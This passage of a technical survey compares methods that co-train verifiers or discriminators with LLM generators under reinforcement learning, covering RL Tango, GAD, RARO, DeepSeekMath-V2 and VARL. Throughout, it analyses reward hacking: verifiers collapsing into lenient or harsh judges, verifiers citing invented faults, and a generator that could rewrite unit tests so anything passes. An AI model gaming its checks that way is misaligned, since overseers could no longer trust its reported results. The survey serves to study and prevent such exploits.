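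Weights proportional to one over the count would remove the imbalance completely. But each right solution would then count 15 times as much as a wrong one, and 127 times as much in a batch with only two right solutions, so a couple of odd examples could dominate the update. The square root looks like a compromise, though the paper doesn't explain the choice. A running average of the counts keeps the weights from changing sharply between batches.

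The weight has to be applied after the rewards are normalized. All the verdicts in a group concern the same solution and share one weight, so dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel a weight applied beforehand.

*RL Tango* describes its collapse only in words, but Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) plotted a similar one in *CoVerRL*. They had a single model generate solutions and judge them. With no answer key, they treated the most common answer among the model's samples as correct. When they combined this with an existing method in which the model revises any solution it has rejected, the model came to reject nearly every answer, right or wrong. Accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero, and first-attempt accuracy collapsed soon after.

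Pan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the examples as well as their number. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble one another, while wrong solutions differ in many ways, so the judge learns far more about what wrong solutions look like. Their own system uses equal numbers of positive and negative examples and did not collapse. But it also used GRPO, whereas the failed combination used PPO, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from balancing the examples.

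PRIME balances its data earlier, by discarding problems that the current generator solves too often or too rarely. This also helps the generator, which learns little from such problems.

Verifiers can also collapse in the opposite direction, approving almost everything. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this happening to a model that served as its own verifier. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, dropped by roughly 19 points over 400 steps, ending well below where it started. With a separate verifier, the generator can raise its reward only by changing its outputs, but when the two share weights, the reward also rises if the verifier becomes more lenient. RL Tango prevents this by giving the verifier its own weights and rewarding it only for agreement with the answer key.

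*$V_1$* (2026) warns that a generator rewarded for both solving and judging in the same training run may start to write empty or plainly wrong solutions, because these are the easiest to judge. As a safeguard, the paper trains the verifier only on pairs that include at least one correct solution.

### What RL Tango gained

The table shows accuracy in percent after 200 generator steps.

| Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with Tango |
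|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| Average | 37.0 | 46.1 |

*RL Tango* highlights that Tango doubled GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. Tango solved six and GRPO solved three, with one attempt at each problem. Three extra successes are about as surprising as three heads in three coin tosses. Tango solved 11 more problems than GRPO across the two AIME sets and AMC 2023, which have 100 problems in total. Because the average weights every benchmark equally, those 11 problems account for about 70% of the nine-point gain in that average.

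The larger benchmarks give a steadier estimate of the gain, about seven points. On MATH500, that is 34 more problems out of 500. The average also rose with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, from 37.2 to 46.7 with one and from 37.1 to 46.9 with the other. Accuracy on four tests outside mathematics rose from 57.6 to 61.1 with GRPO, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

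A comparison with PRIME is less conclusive. The paper reports averages of 44.8 for PRIME, rerun with the same data and base model, and 49.5 for a longer, 300-step Tango run. But the two tied on AIME 2024 and were within two points of each other on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Seven problems on the other two tests account for most of the difference in averages.

Tango took 60 generator steps to reach the accuracy that plain GRPO reached after 200. The reduction in computing time was smaller, because Tango also spends time training the verifier and generating its commentary on every solution.

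Tango's trained verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the errors in step-by-step solutions. The score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions, so a verifier that labels every solution faulty gets zero. The next-best process reward model of similar size in the comparison scored 42.1, and the PRIME team's reward model scored 35.1. Tango's verifier did best on the hardest problems and trailed clearly on easy ones. Llama-3.1-70B, a far larger model with no special training for the task, scored 52.7.

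To find out which model drove the improvement, the researchers used 1.5-billion-parameter models for both roles on the last-letter task, where software can check every step. With the generator fixed, the verifier improved for a while and then levelled off, since it kept receiving the same kinds of solution. With the verifier fixed, the generator made no progress for the first 20 training steps and finished below plain GRPO, which had no verifier. Updating both produced the best generator and the best verifier.

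The fixed-verifier result is reasonable evidence that a bad verifier can be worse than none. It is weaker evidence for co-training, because the fixed verifier had only a few dozen steps of preparation, mainly to learn the format. A better test would be to train a verifier properly and then freeze it. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) also reports that freezing the verifier lowered results on all five of its benchmarks, as the verifier's error rate rose while the generator improved, but this frozen verifier was also no better than the base model.

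### Do sampled judgments resist reward hacking?

*RL Tango*'s verifier samples its judgments as text, which the paper argues makes it harder to hack than PRIME's. The verifier may accept a step once and reject the same step the next time, so the generator has no fixed score to exploit.

This is partly right, because the noise from random verdicts of +1 and −1 would hide the negligible score differences that GRPO can magnify. But the generator can still exploit a real loophole. Suppose a confident phrase raises the chance of approval from 60% to 95%. Before the division by K, the average reward for a step rises from 0.2 to 0.9. A policy gradient averages over many samples, so the generator still learns to use the phrase, and the randomness mostly just slows that learning.

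The experiments don't settle the question either, because the verifier had little influence late in training. In the GRPO runs, α decays exponentially from 0.1 to 0.001, and the paper gives the risk of reward hacking as a reason for the decay. If the decay is spread evenly over 200 training steps, α falls to 0.01 by step 100. At 0.001, even ten steps that each pull one standard deviation in the same direction would move the advantage by only 0.01. Hacking usually appears after long optimization against a reward model, but by then this generator was learning almost entirely from the answer key.

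The main results don't separate the effect of sampling verdicts from the effects of the system's other features. Tango and PRIME differ in the size of the units they score, how they train the reward model and how they combine its scores with the outcome reward. A direct test would keep Tango's verifier and α schedule and compare sampled verdicts with the verifier's average verdict on each step. It would also hold α high enough that the generator could gain reward by hacking the verifier.

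Written reasoning may still make a verifier more accurate. When Pan and colleagues removed the extended reasoning from their verifier, its responses shrank within 100 steps from more than 500 tokens to bare statements that the answer was right or wrong, and it became less accurate. But written reasoning did not protect the judges of Liu, Yu and colleagues from reward hacking.

### Scoring slices of reasoning

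RL Tango relies on the generator to mark its own steps. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens with no such marks. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, cut this text at natural breaks, such as new lines or words like "Therefore", and join the pieces into slices of roughly 320 tokens. A second model, which they call the discriminator, gives each slice a 1 if the reasoning looks sound and a 0 if not. The generator's reward is

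(1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + (average slice score)

Both parts of the reward keep equal weight throughout the run, so misleading the judge can raise this generator's reward much more than it can raise Tango's. A wrong answer earns 1 if every slice passes, the same as a right answer in which every slice fails.

The discriminator has two rewards. One is the standard adversarial objective, which rewards it for telling the generator's slices from reference slices written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The other, at half the weight, rewards it when its slice scores match the correctness of the final answer. This second signal is crude. If a solution has nine sound slices and one with an error that makes the final answer wrong, an accurate discriminator's scores match the answer's incorrectness on only one slice in ten, while a discriminator that rejects every slice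 matches on all ten. Liu, Ye and colleagues acknowledge the noise and rely on the adversarial reward to stabilize the signal.

Before joint training, the discriminator is fine-tuned on judgments from OpenAI's o4-mini, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels. Long slices of reasoning can still cause class imbalance, because they nearly always contain some flaw and so most are labeled "incorrect". Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed near 61% for slices of 320 to 800 tokens and fell to 56.5% at 1,120 tokens, about what the generator achieved with no discriminator. Very short slices also did badly, probably because so few of them contain an error.

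The full method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 54.0% to 61.3% on AIME 2024, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 43.7% to 53.7%. These figures average three training runs with ten attempts each, so they are less noisy than Tango's, although AIME has only 30 problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced part of the 7.3- and 10.0-point gains, because they are measured from the starting models. The paper separates these contributions for the Qwen model.

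| Training of the Qwen model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Reward for final answers only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Plus a frozen, unprepared critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| Plus a frozen, fine-tuned discriminator | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Updated, agreement reward only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Updated, adversarial reward only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Updated, both rewards | 61.3 | 44.3 |

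On AIME 2024, the full system scores 5.0 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. Using a frozen discriminator provides 2.3 of those points, and updating it adds the other 2.7. This discriminator was properly prepared before being frozen, unlike the verifier in the last-letter task, so the comparison is a better test of co-training, and the benefit is correspondingly modest. There is no such breakdown for the Llama model.

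The adversarial reward alone helped slightly more than the reward based on known answers. Part of the gain may therefore come from imitating DeepSeek-R1, whose style the discriminator learns to recognize. In a separate experiment on style transfer, Liu, Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's, then trained a generator against it. Human experts could distinguish the generator's slices from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before this training and 55.9% of the time afterwards. These results are little evidence of whether the generator's reasoning is sound.

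Co-training took slightly longer than ordinary reinforcement learning, 19 hours rather than 16. The increase was small because the discriminator outputs its verdict early and the software cuts it off after 128 tokens. Without that limit, training took 43 hours and accuracy was no better. In another variant, the generator stopped after three slices and received no reward for a final answer. This variant reached 57.7% on AIME 2024 in six hours, compared with 56.3% when only final answers were rewarded.

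### Proofs and invented faults

A proof often has no final answer to check against an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to match grades from mathematicians instead. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier lists the faults in a proof and then grades it. Its reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the expert's.

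Under this reward, the verifier can correctly score a proof 0, cite a made-up fault as the reason, and still earn full reward. A generator that revises its proof in response would then be fixing a problem the proof doesn't have.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole by having experts grade the verifier's analyses as well. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce those grades by checking whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward is a product:

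format × closeness to the expert's grade × quality of the analysis

The terms are multiplied, so a correct grade backed by an invented fault gets no reward if the meta-verifier scores the analysis 0. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed equally accurate. That score was also part of the reward, so some of the increase could be reward hacking.

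The generator also has to follow each proof with a self-assessment. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's grade for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. That score combines the accuracy of the grade the generator gives its proof with the quality of its analysis. If the analysis is otherwise good, a perfect proof that the generator rates as perfect earns 1, a worthless proof that it rates as worthless earns 0.24, and a worthless proof that it rates as perfect earns 0. Before this training, the generator tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

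The two models improve in long rounds, unlike Tango's, which alternate every few steps. Each round trains the verifier first and then starts the generator from the verifier's weights. The next verifier starts from a model that combines the skills of verifying and writing proofs. Between rounds, the generator's latest proofs must be graded to train the new verifier, and their errors are subtler and take experts longer to find.

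For the last two rounds, software replaced the experts entirely. It ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. The software discarded unclear cases. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figures. The procedure guards against invented faults better than against missed ones. If the verifier misses an error every time, the flawed proof becomes a positive example, which trains the next verifier to miss the error too.

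Human experts graded the final system's proofs as an outside check. They marked its best proofs as complete for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, they gave it 118 points out of 120, where the best human score was 90. A generator that had only learned to fool its verifier could not have earned these scores. The scores also depended heavily on search, since the system started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The paper includes no run in which the verifier stays frozen after the first round, so it is unclear how much the repeated updates contributed.

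## Training a discriminator from human or teacher examples

For many tasks, developers have only a collection of good outputs, such as published poems or a stronger model's answers, with no answer key and nobody to grade the generator's work. They can fine-tune the generator to reproduce these examples token by token, or they can train a discriminator on the examples and use its score as the reward. In the second case, the examples are the only outside reference for what counts as a good output.

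Early versions of this idea, such as SeqGAN and its successors in the late 2010s, mostly performed worse on text than ordinary likelihood training, which raises the probability of real text. Likelihood training gives the generator a target at every token, while a discriminator typically gives it one number for a whole text. The small networks of the time also wrote text that a discriminator could easily reject, so most samples scored about equally badly and the generator had little to learn from. Generators that did improve often narrowed their output to a few safe sentences.

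A large pretrained model already writes fluent, relevant answers, some closer to the examples than others. A pretrained discriminator can also detect more than broken grammar.

### Imitating GPT-5-Chat

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, from Microsoft Research, applies the idea to a proprietary teacher that gives outsiders its text but not its token probabilities. The method is called generative adversarial distillation (GAD). The researchers collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Their discriminator, a copy of the student with an extra output layer, reads a prompt and a response and returns a score D, which can be any number, not just a probability.

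For a teacher response T and a student response S to the same prompt, the discriminator learns to minimize

−log σ(D(T) − D(S)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the teacher's response always marked as preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the teacher's response scores 2 and the student's scores 1, and 0.69 if they score the same.

Training runs as follows:

1. For one pass through the data, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's responses, and the discriminator learns to tell the two models apart.
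2. The student then writes eight responses to each prompt. The reward for each response is its score, D(S).
3. GRPO updates the student, with a small KL penalty (β = 0.001).
4. The discriminator pairs each of the eight responses with the teacher's and updates on the loss above.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for two more passes through the data.

GPT-4o graded the student's response and a reference answer from 1 to 10 each. The reported score is the student's percentage of the two marks combined, so 50 means parity. The table shows results for the largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, on held-out chat prompts and three other test sets. The last column is the mean response length on the chat prompts, in tokens.

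| Model | Chat | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 329 |
| Student before training | 50.0 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 322 |
| Student, fine-tuning only | 50.6 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 49.7 | 319 |
| Student, GAD | 52.1 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.6 | 439 |

The scale makes the differences look smaller than they are. If the reference answer gets 8 out of 10, a score of 50.6 corresponds to a mark of about 8.2 and a score of 52.1 to about 8.7. GAD beat fine-tuning on all four test sets with all five students, and human annotators preferred its responses more than half the time in almost every comparison.

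The student and discriminator need to be fairly evenly matched. Skipping the initial fine-tuning lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's chat score from 50.8 to 49.7. The paper attributes this to the discriminator distinguishing the student from the teacher too easily. Giving a 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator also lowered its score, from 48.9 to 47.8.

### Did updating the discriminator prevent reward hacking?

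The paper compares GAD, which keeps updating the discriminator during training, with a version that uses a frozen one. For the frozen version, the researchers fine-tuned a student, trained a discriminator on its responses for two passes, froze the discriminator, and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. With GAD, training stayed stable for thousands of steps, and the researchers reported no sign of reward hacking.

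The contrast with the frozen run is convincing, but the claim of no reward hacking is weaker. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable response length. The paper doesn't give the acceptable range or the number of checkpoints that fell outside it. If some GAD checkpoints drifted toward long responses, this rule would have excluded them from the results.

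Even the chosen checkpoints produce long responses. The 14-billion-parameter student wrote 33% more than its teacher on the chat prompts and 77% more on Dolly. The paper says that GAD preserves the original model's typical response length, but on the chat prompts the original model averaged 322 tokens and the GAD student 439. The student also outscored its teacher on all four test sets, which shouldn't happen if it only imitates the teacher. The likeliest explanation is that GPT-4o gives higher scores for some of the extra length, though the paper doesn't test this.

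In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) reran GAD at Meta with two student models and three judges. GAD was the baseline for their own method, so they had no reason to exaggerate its performance. Averaged over four test sets, it beat fine-tuning in all six combinations of student and judge, by 0.1 to 2.4 points. The benefit looks real, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

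### Pairwise and cross-entropy losses

Most earlier discriminators used the cross-entropy loss, which for the same two responses is

−log σ(D(T)) − log(1 − σ(D(S)))

Cross-entropy loss is computed on each response separately, while the pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the human or teacher example scores 5 and the student's response scores 4, the pairwise loss is 0.31, the same as for scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The cross-entropy loss is 4.02 for the first pair and 0.95 for the second, so a discriminator trained with cross-entropy also has to learn the right overall score level for each prompt. This doesn't help the student, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score.

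In GAD's comparison, a 3-billion-parameter student trained with the pairwise loss scored 48.9 on the chat prompts and averaged 47.9 on the other sets. With cross-entropy, it scored 47.9 and 46.4, barely better than the 47.5 and 46.2 from fine-tuning alone. A single comparison on one small model is modest evidence for a general rule.

Ma and colleagues proved what an ideal discriminator would learn from the pairwise loss. For each response, its score is

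log(teacher's probability / student's probability) + c

where c is the same for every response to a given prompt. Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, and that the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and the student only 20%. A's score then exceeds B's by log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16, or about 2.77, and the student learns to give A more often.

The ideal cross-entropy discriminator computes the same log ratio without c. Since GRPO removes c, the two ideal discriminators would train the student identically. The difference GAD found must therefore come from how well real discriminators learn from limited data.

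The log ratio also helps explain which of the teacher's habits the student picks up. Averaged over the student's own responses, it equals −KL(student ‖ teacher), apart from the constant. If the discriminator stays ideal at every step, GAD's policy gradient is the gradient of this quantity, which penalizes the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't. Fine-tuning instead reduces KL(teacher ‖ student), an average over the teacher's responses, which penalizes the student for leaving out anything the teacher might write.

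A toy experiment in the GAD paper shows how GAD differs from fine-tuning. The teacher's distribution over ten outcomes had several peaks, and the student could only represent one. Fine-tuning spread the student's probability over all ten outcomes, while GAD concentrated it on a peak the student could match. GAD's result is probably better for a small model that can't reproduce everything its teacher does, although the student loses some of the teacher's variety.

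### When the generator catches up

If the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly, every log ratio is zero and every response to a prompt gets the same score. For a discriminator that outputs probabilities, this means D equals 1/2 everywhere. The reward then provides no training signal, which is fine if the student has nothing left to learn.

A trained discriminator never gives outputs exactly equal scores, and GRPO's normalization magnifies the small random differences. The student can therefore keep receiving full-sized updates in arbitrary directions even when its outputs nearly match the examples.

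Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, argue that the pairwise loss can push the student's responses toward the same score long before the student matches the teacher. Suppose the teacher's response scores 2 and two student responses both score 0. The average loss is 0.127. If the student responses score 1 and −1 instead, their mean is unchanged but the average loss rises to 0.181. For a given mean, the loss is lowest when all the student's responses score the same, but GRPO can only learn from differences between their scores.

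The pressure to flatten scores within a group is real but seems to affect a minority of groups. In a full GAD run, about 8.5% of groups had a score spread less than 15% of the overall spread, and this share barely changed between the start and end of training. The argument for flattening treats the scores in one group as free to move independently, but across many prompts a discriminator lowers its loss by scoring responses higher when they resemble the teacher's, as the log-ratio formula implies.

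In actual runs, the student also stays far from matching the teacher perfectly. Ma and colleagues tested the discriminator on fresh pairs before each of 748 updates in one GAD run. It picked out the teacher's response 89% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect match. GAD's own paper reported that a student the same size as the one in that run came within a point of the teacher's chat score. A judge can evidently rate a student almost as highly as its teacher even when the student's responses are easy to recognize. The discriminator may therefore rely heavily on mannerisms that don't affect quality.

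### Comparing two answers side by side

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes the same difficulty with a discriminator that reasons in words before giving a verdict. (The paper calls it a critic, but its job is to recognize the expert's answer, not to list faults.) In the first design, the discriminator read one answer and decided whether an expert or the generator had written it. As the generator improves, the discriminator is reduced to guessing, and the generator's rewards become random 0s and 1s.

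Their method, RARO, shows the discriminator the expert's and the generator's answers to the same question without revealing which is which. The discriminator can pick one as the expert's or declare a tie. It reads both answers together, whereas GAD's discriminator scores each response alone and only the loss compares them. The table shows the rewards RARO used for mathematics.

| Discriminator's verdict | Discriminator's reward | Generator's reward |
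|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the generator's answer | 0 | 1 |

The discriminator earns 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it does best to declare one whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. If it is 80% sure, choosing earns 0.8 on average, and if it can only guess, choosing earns 0.5. Once the answers are indistinguishable, every comparison is a tie, the generator always receives 0.6, and every advantage is zero. The generator still stops learning from the reward, but it avoids the random updates. In training, the discriminator settled at declaring ties about 70% of the time.

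In RARO, a single language model acts as both generator and discriminator, with a different prompt for each role, and learns from a batch that mixes the two kinds of output. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step of ordinary reinforcement learning with a checker. The discriminator loses reward whenever it mistakes the generator's answer for the expert's, which gives RARO some protection against the leniency of Soft-SVeRL's self-verifying model. But when Cai and colleagues removed the discriminator's written reasoning, it declared a tie every time and the generator stopped learning.

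The next table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown and the 7-billion-parameter version on the other two tasks. The first two columns of figures show accuracy in percent, and the last shows how often GPT-5 preferred the generated poem to a published one.

| Training | Countdown | DeepMath | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
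| Best other method without a checker | 40.4 | 49.3 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | n/a |

Countdown asks for an expression that combines four given numbers to make 24. GPT-5 wrote the expert answers, and the researchers discarded the problems that it couldn't solve. The discriminator can check the arithmetic in both the expert's and the generator's answers, so it can identify a wrong expression as the generator's, but a valid one is hard to tell from the expert's. Resembling the expert is therefore almost the same as being correct, and RARO nearly matches training with a checker.

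The gap between RARO and training with a checker is wider on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems where checking an answer often means solving the problem. Across three model sizes, RARO beat the best alternative without a checker by 3.6 to 8.2 points but fell 6.7 to 9.6 points short of training with one. The experiment shows that RARO can teach mathematical reasoning, but the method isn't needed here because the expert answers were just the correct final answers, and comparing a model's answers with them directly produces a better model.

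Poetry is closer to the intended use. The experiment used about 40,000 published poems. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each, and the original poem served as the expert's answer. RARO's model won against 64 of 256 published poems, compared with 15 for fine-tuning. That's a large improvement, but GPT-5 was the only judge, and a 25% win rate is still far below an even 50%. Training was also less steady than on the other tasks. The rewards of both roles fluctuated, as did the score on held-out prompts, though that score rose overall.

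Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, testing the smallest model on DeepMath. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the discriminator judged answers one at a time, to 38.6% without the tie option, and to 39.4% with separate models for the two roles. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The side-by-side comparison probably matters, but the benefit of sharing one model could easily be due to chance.

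After training, the discriminator could still distinguish many better answers from worse ones. Using it to choose among 16 answers to each problem in a knockout tournament raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%.

### Rewards for individual tokens

RARO learns from finished answers and ignores how the expert reached them. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the expert's written reasoning as well. Their discriminator reads a solution and gives each token a probability D that it belongs to good reasoning. The token's reward is

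log D − log(1 − D)

which is 0 when D is 0.5 and about 2.2 when D is 0.9.

Fanconi and colleagues label a generated solution good if it reaches the same final answer as the expert's, and bad if it doesn't. They also add damaged copies of the expert's solutions, with changed numbers or arithmetic signs, as bad examples. They don't simply label everything the expert wrote good and everything the generator wrote bad, because that would teach the discriminator to recognize writing style.

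The discriminator can score only the last token of a solution, every fifteenth token, or every token. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with human-written solutions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert solutions | 70.1 | 66.6 | 76.6 |
| Learned reward, last token | 85.8 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| Learned reward, every 15th token | 78.8 | 67.6 | 87.8 |
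| Learned reward, every token | 38.4 | 64.6 | 89.6 |
| Reward for correct final answers | 89.0 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

Scoring the last token beat fine-tuning by about 14 to 16 points here. On two harder benchmarks, one medical and one covering many subjects, it did better in four of six comparisons, by at most 1.7 points, and did worse in the other two, by 1.9 and 3.9 points. The four gains are small enough that they could be due to chance.

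Scoring every token was the least stable option. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to noise, since a discriminator that judges every token has more chances to be wrong. Scoring every token was also unlikely to help much, because their algorithm averages the token rewards over the whole solution and gives every token the same advantage, so the generator never receives the discriminator's token-level feedback.

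The token rewards did better at locating errors. The researchers inserted one error into a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. It fell within one token of the error 48% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. But the discriminator had seen the same kinds of error in its damaged training examples, so the test doesn't show how well it finds other kinds.

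The discriminator could also choose among 16 sampled solutions, and its choice was more accurate than a random one in 26 of 27 settings. But a majority vote, which picks the most common answer and needs no reward model, can work better. On GSM8K with the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the discriminator that scored the last token added 11.3 points, while the majority vote added 15.6.

### Resemblance and truth

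In one of these experiments, Fanconi and colleagues stopped using agreement with the expert's final answer and trained the discriminator only to separate the expert's work from the generator's. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 56% to 31%, and the correlation between the learned reward and correctness dropped from 0.47 to 0.18. Most of what the discriminator learned was not about whether the reasoning was right.

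The better labels work because they reintroduce an answer key. On GSM8K, matching the expert's final answer is practically the same as being correct, even though the method uses no separate checker. Rewarding correct final answers directly gave higher accuracy than the last-token reward in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Essays and poems have no final answer to match, so they can't be labeled this way.

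Rewarding a generator for resembling the examples also teaches it their faults. If a teacher gets a question wrong more often than the student does, an ideal discriminator scores the wrong answer above the right one, and training pushes the student to make the mistake as often as the teacher. Fine-tuning on the same examples has the same flaw. The GAD, RARO and token-reward experiments did not test how quickly a generator picks up a known fault planted in the examples. For Countdown, the researchers had removed failures from the examples beforehand.

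The log ratio also limits how far the generator can improve on the examples. If the generator produces an answer better than anything the expert would write, the expert's probability for that answer is close to zero, so an ideal discriminator gives it a very low score.

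## Combining a discriminator with a task reward

A discriminator rewards outputs that resemble the examples, so a generator can score well without doing the task. A task reward, such as one based on unit tests, gives credit to any output that passes, however little it resembles the examples. Several recent systems train the generator on both rewards.

Suppose a generator has to repair a program and earns a reward of 1 if the program then passes its tests. It could earn the full reward by rewriting the tests so that anything passes. Programmers rarely submit repairs like that, so a discriminator trained on human repairs can learn to recognize them. A one-line edit that leaves the bug in place may look human-written, but it fails the tests. To earn both rewards, the generator must produce an output that passes the tests and looks human-written, which usually means a real repair.

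This reasoning holds only if the exploit is rare among the examples and visible to the discriminator. It also depends on how developers combine the two rewards, since a large enough reward from one can make up for zero reward from the other.

### VARL's gated reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, describe a system from MIT called VARL, short for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. The reward for an output is

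(1 if it passes the task's check, otherwise 0) × g(D)

where D is the discriminator's probability that the output is a demonstration, and g is a function that turns this probability into a reward. The check acts as a gate: an output that fails earns nothing, however natural it looks.

In each training step, the generator writes eight outputs for each prompt and the software checks them. GRPO then updates the generator on the gated rewards, and the discriminator trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and passing outputs. The discriminator doesn't train on failed outputs because its scores for them don't affect the reward.

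Developers can control what the discriminator reads with a feature map, a function that extracts from the raw output whatever they want the generator to imitate. For bug fixing, the map removes the model's reasoning and keeps the finished program. For stories, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, writes a short description of the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and the discriminator reads only that description.

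Damani and colleagues split the average reward on a prompt into two factors:

pass rate × (sum over z of q(z) × g(D(z)))

Here z is a possible set of features and q(z) is its share among the generator's outputs. The split holds only if q is computed over passing outputs, but the paper defines it over all outputs. Suppose half of a generator's repairs are small edits that never pass, with D = 0.5, and half are complete rewrites that always pass, with D = 0.1. With g(D) = D, the true average reward is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 when q covers all outputs, and the correct 0.05 when q covers only passing ones.

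The corrected version also fits the training procedure. The discriminator is trained to distinguish the demonstrations from passing outputs only, so its optimal output is p(z) / (p(z) + q(z)), where p(z) is z's share of the demonstrations and q(z) is its share of the passing outputs.

Outputs that fail the gate earn no reward, and in that sense correctness is the primary goal, as claimed in the paper. But the generator can still gain by giving up some correct outputs to make the rest more natural, because halving the pass rate lowers its expected reward exactly as much as halving the sum.

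### Turning D into a reward

Damani and colleagues consider four versions of g. The table shows the reward from each version at three values of D, and the value of the sum when the discriminator is ideal. In the second row, m is the average of p and q.

| g(D) | D = 0.02 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 | Sum with an ideal discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(D / (1 − D)) | −3.89 | 0 | 4.60 | −KL(q ‖ p) |
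| −log(1 − D) | 0.02 | 0.69 | 4.61 | log 2 − KL(q ‖ m) |
| √(D / (1 − D)) | 0.14 | 1 | 9.95 | 1 − squared Hellinger distance |
| D | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1/2 − (Vincze–Le Cam divergence) / 4 |

The link between the first version and KL divergence is an old result, which *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) derives for simulated control tasks. But this version works badly behind a gate. Its sum is zero when the generator matches the demonstrations exactly and negative otherwise, so a generator that always fails gets the highest total the reward allows, which is 0. A correct output with D = 0.3 earns −0.85 while a failed one earns 0, so the update makes the correct output less likely. PARED's reward, log D, would have the same problem because it is never positive.

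The next two versions are never negative, but they have no upper limit. As D goes from 0.99 to 0.999, −log(1 − D) rises from 4.6 to 6.9 and the square root from 9.9 to 31.6. If the discriminator wrongly gives one output a score near 1, that output can dominate the update.

The simplest choice, g(D) = D, avoids both problems. A single reward always lies between 0 and 1, and the sum becomes

sum over z of p(z) × q(z) / (p(z) + q(z))

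Let p be the share of demonstrations that are of a given kind, and q the share of the generator's passing outputs that are of that kind. The sum of pq / (p + q) over all kinds has no negative terms. It is 1/2 when the shares match and 0 when they don't overlap at all. If 90% of the demonstrations are small edits and 10% are rewrites, and the generator's passing outputs are split evenly between the two, the sum is 0.45/1.4 + 0.05/0.6, or about 0.40. The Vincze–Le Cam divergence in the table measures how far the shares are from matching, and is the sum of (p − q)² / (p + q).

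These sums describe the average reward after the discriminator has caught up, not the exact direction of every update. D stays fixed during a generator update, so the reward for shifting probability toward a feature is D. The slope of the sum, which accounts for the discriminator's next adjustment, is D². Both favour features that the generator produces too rarely, and neither favours any feature once the shares match.

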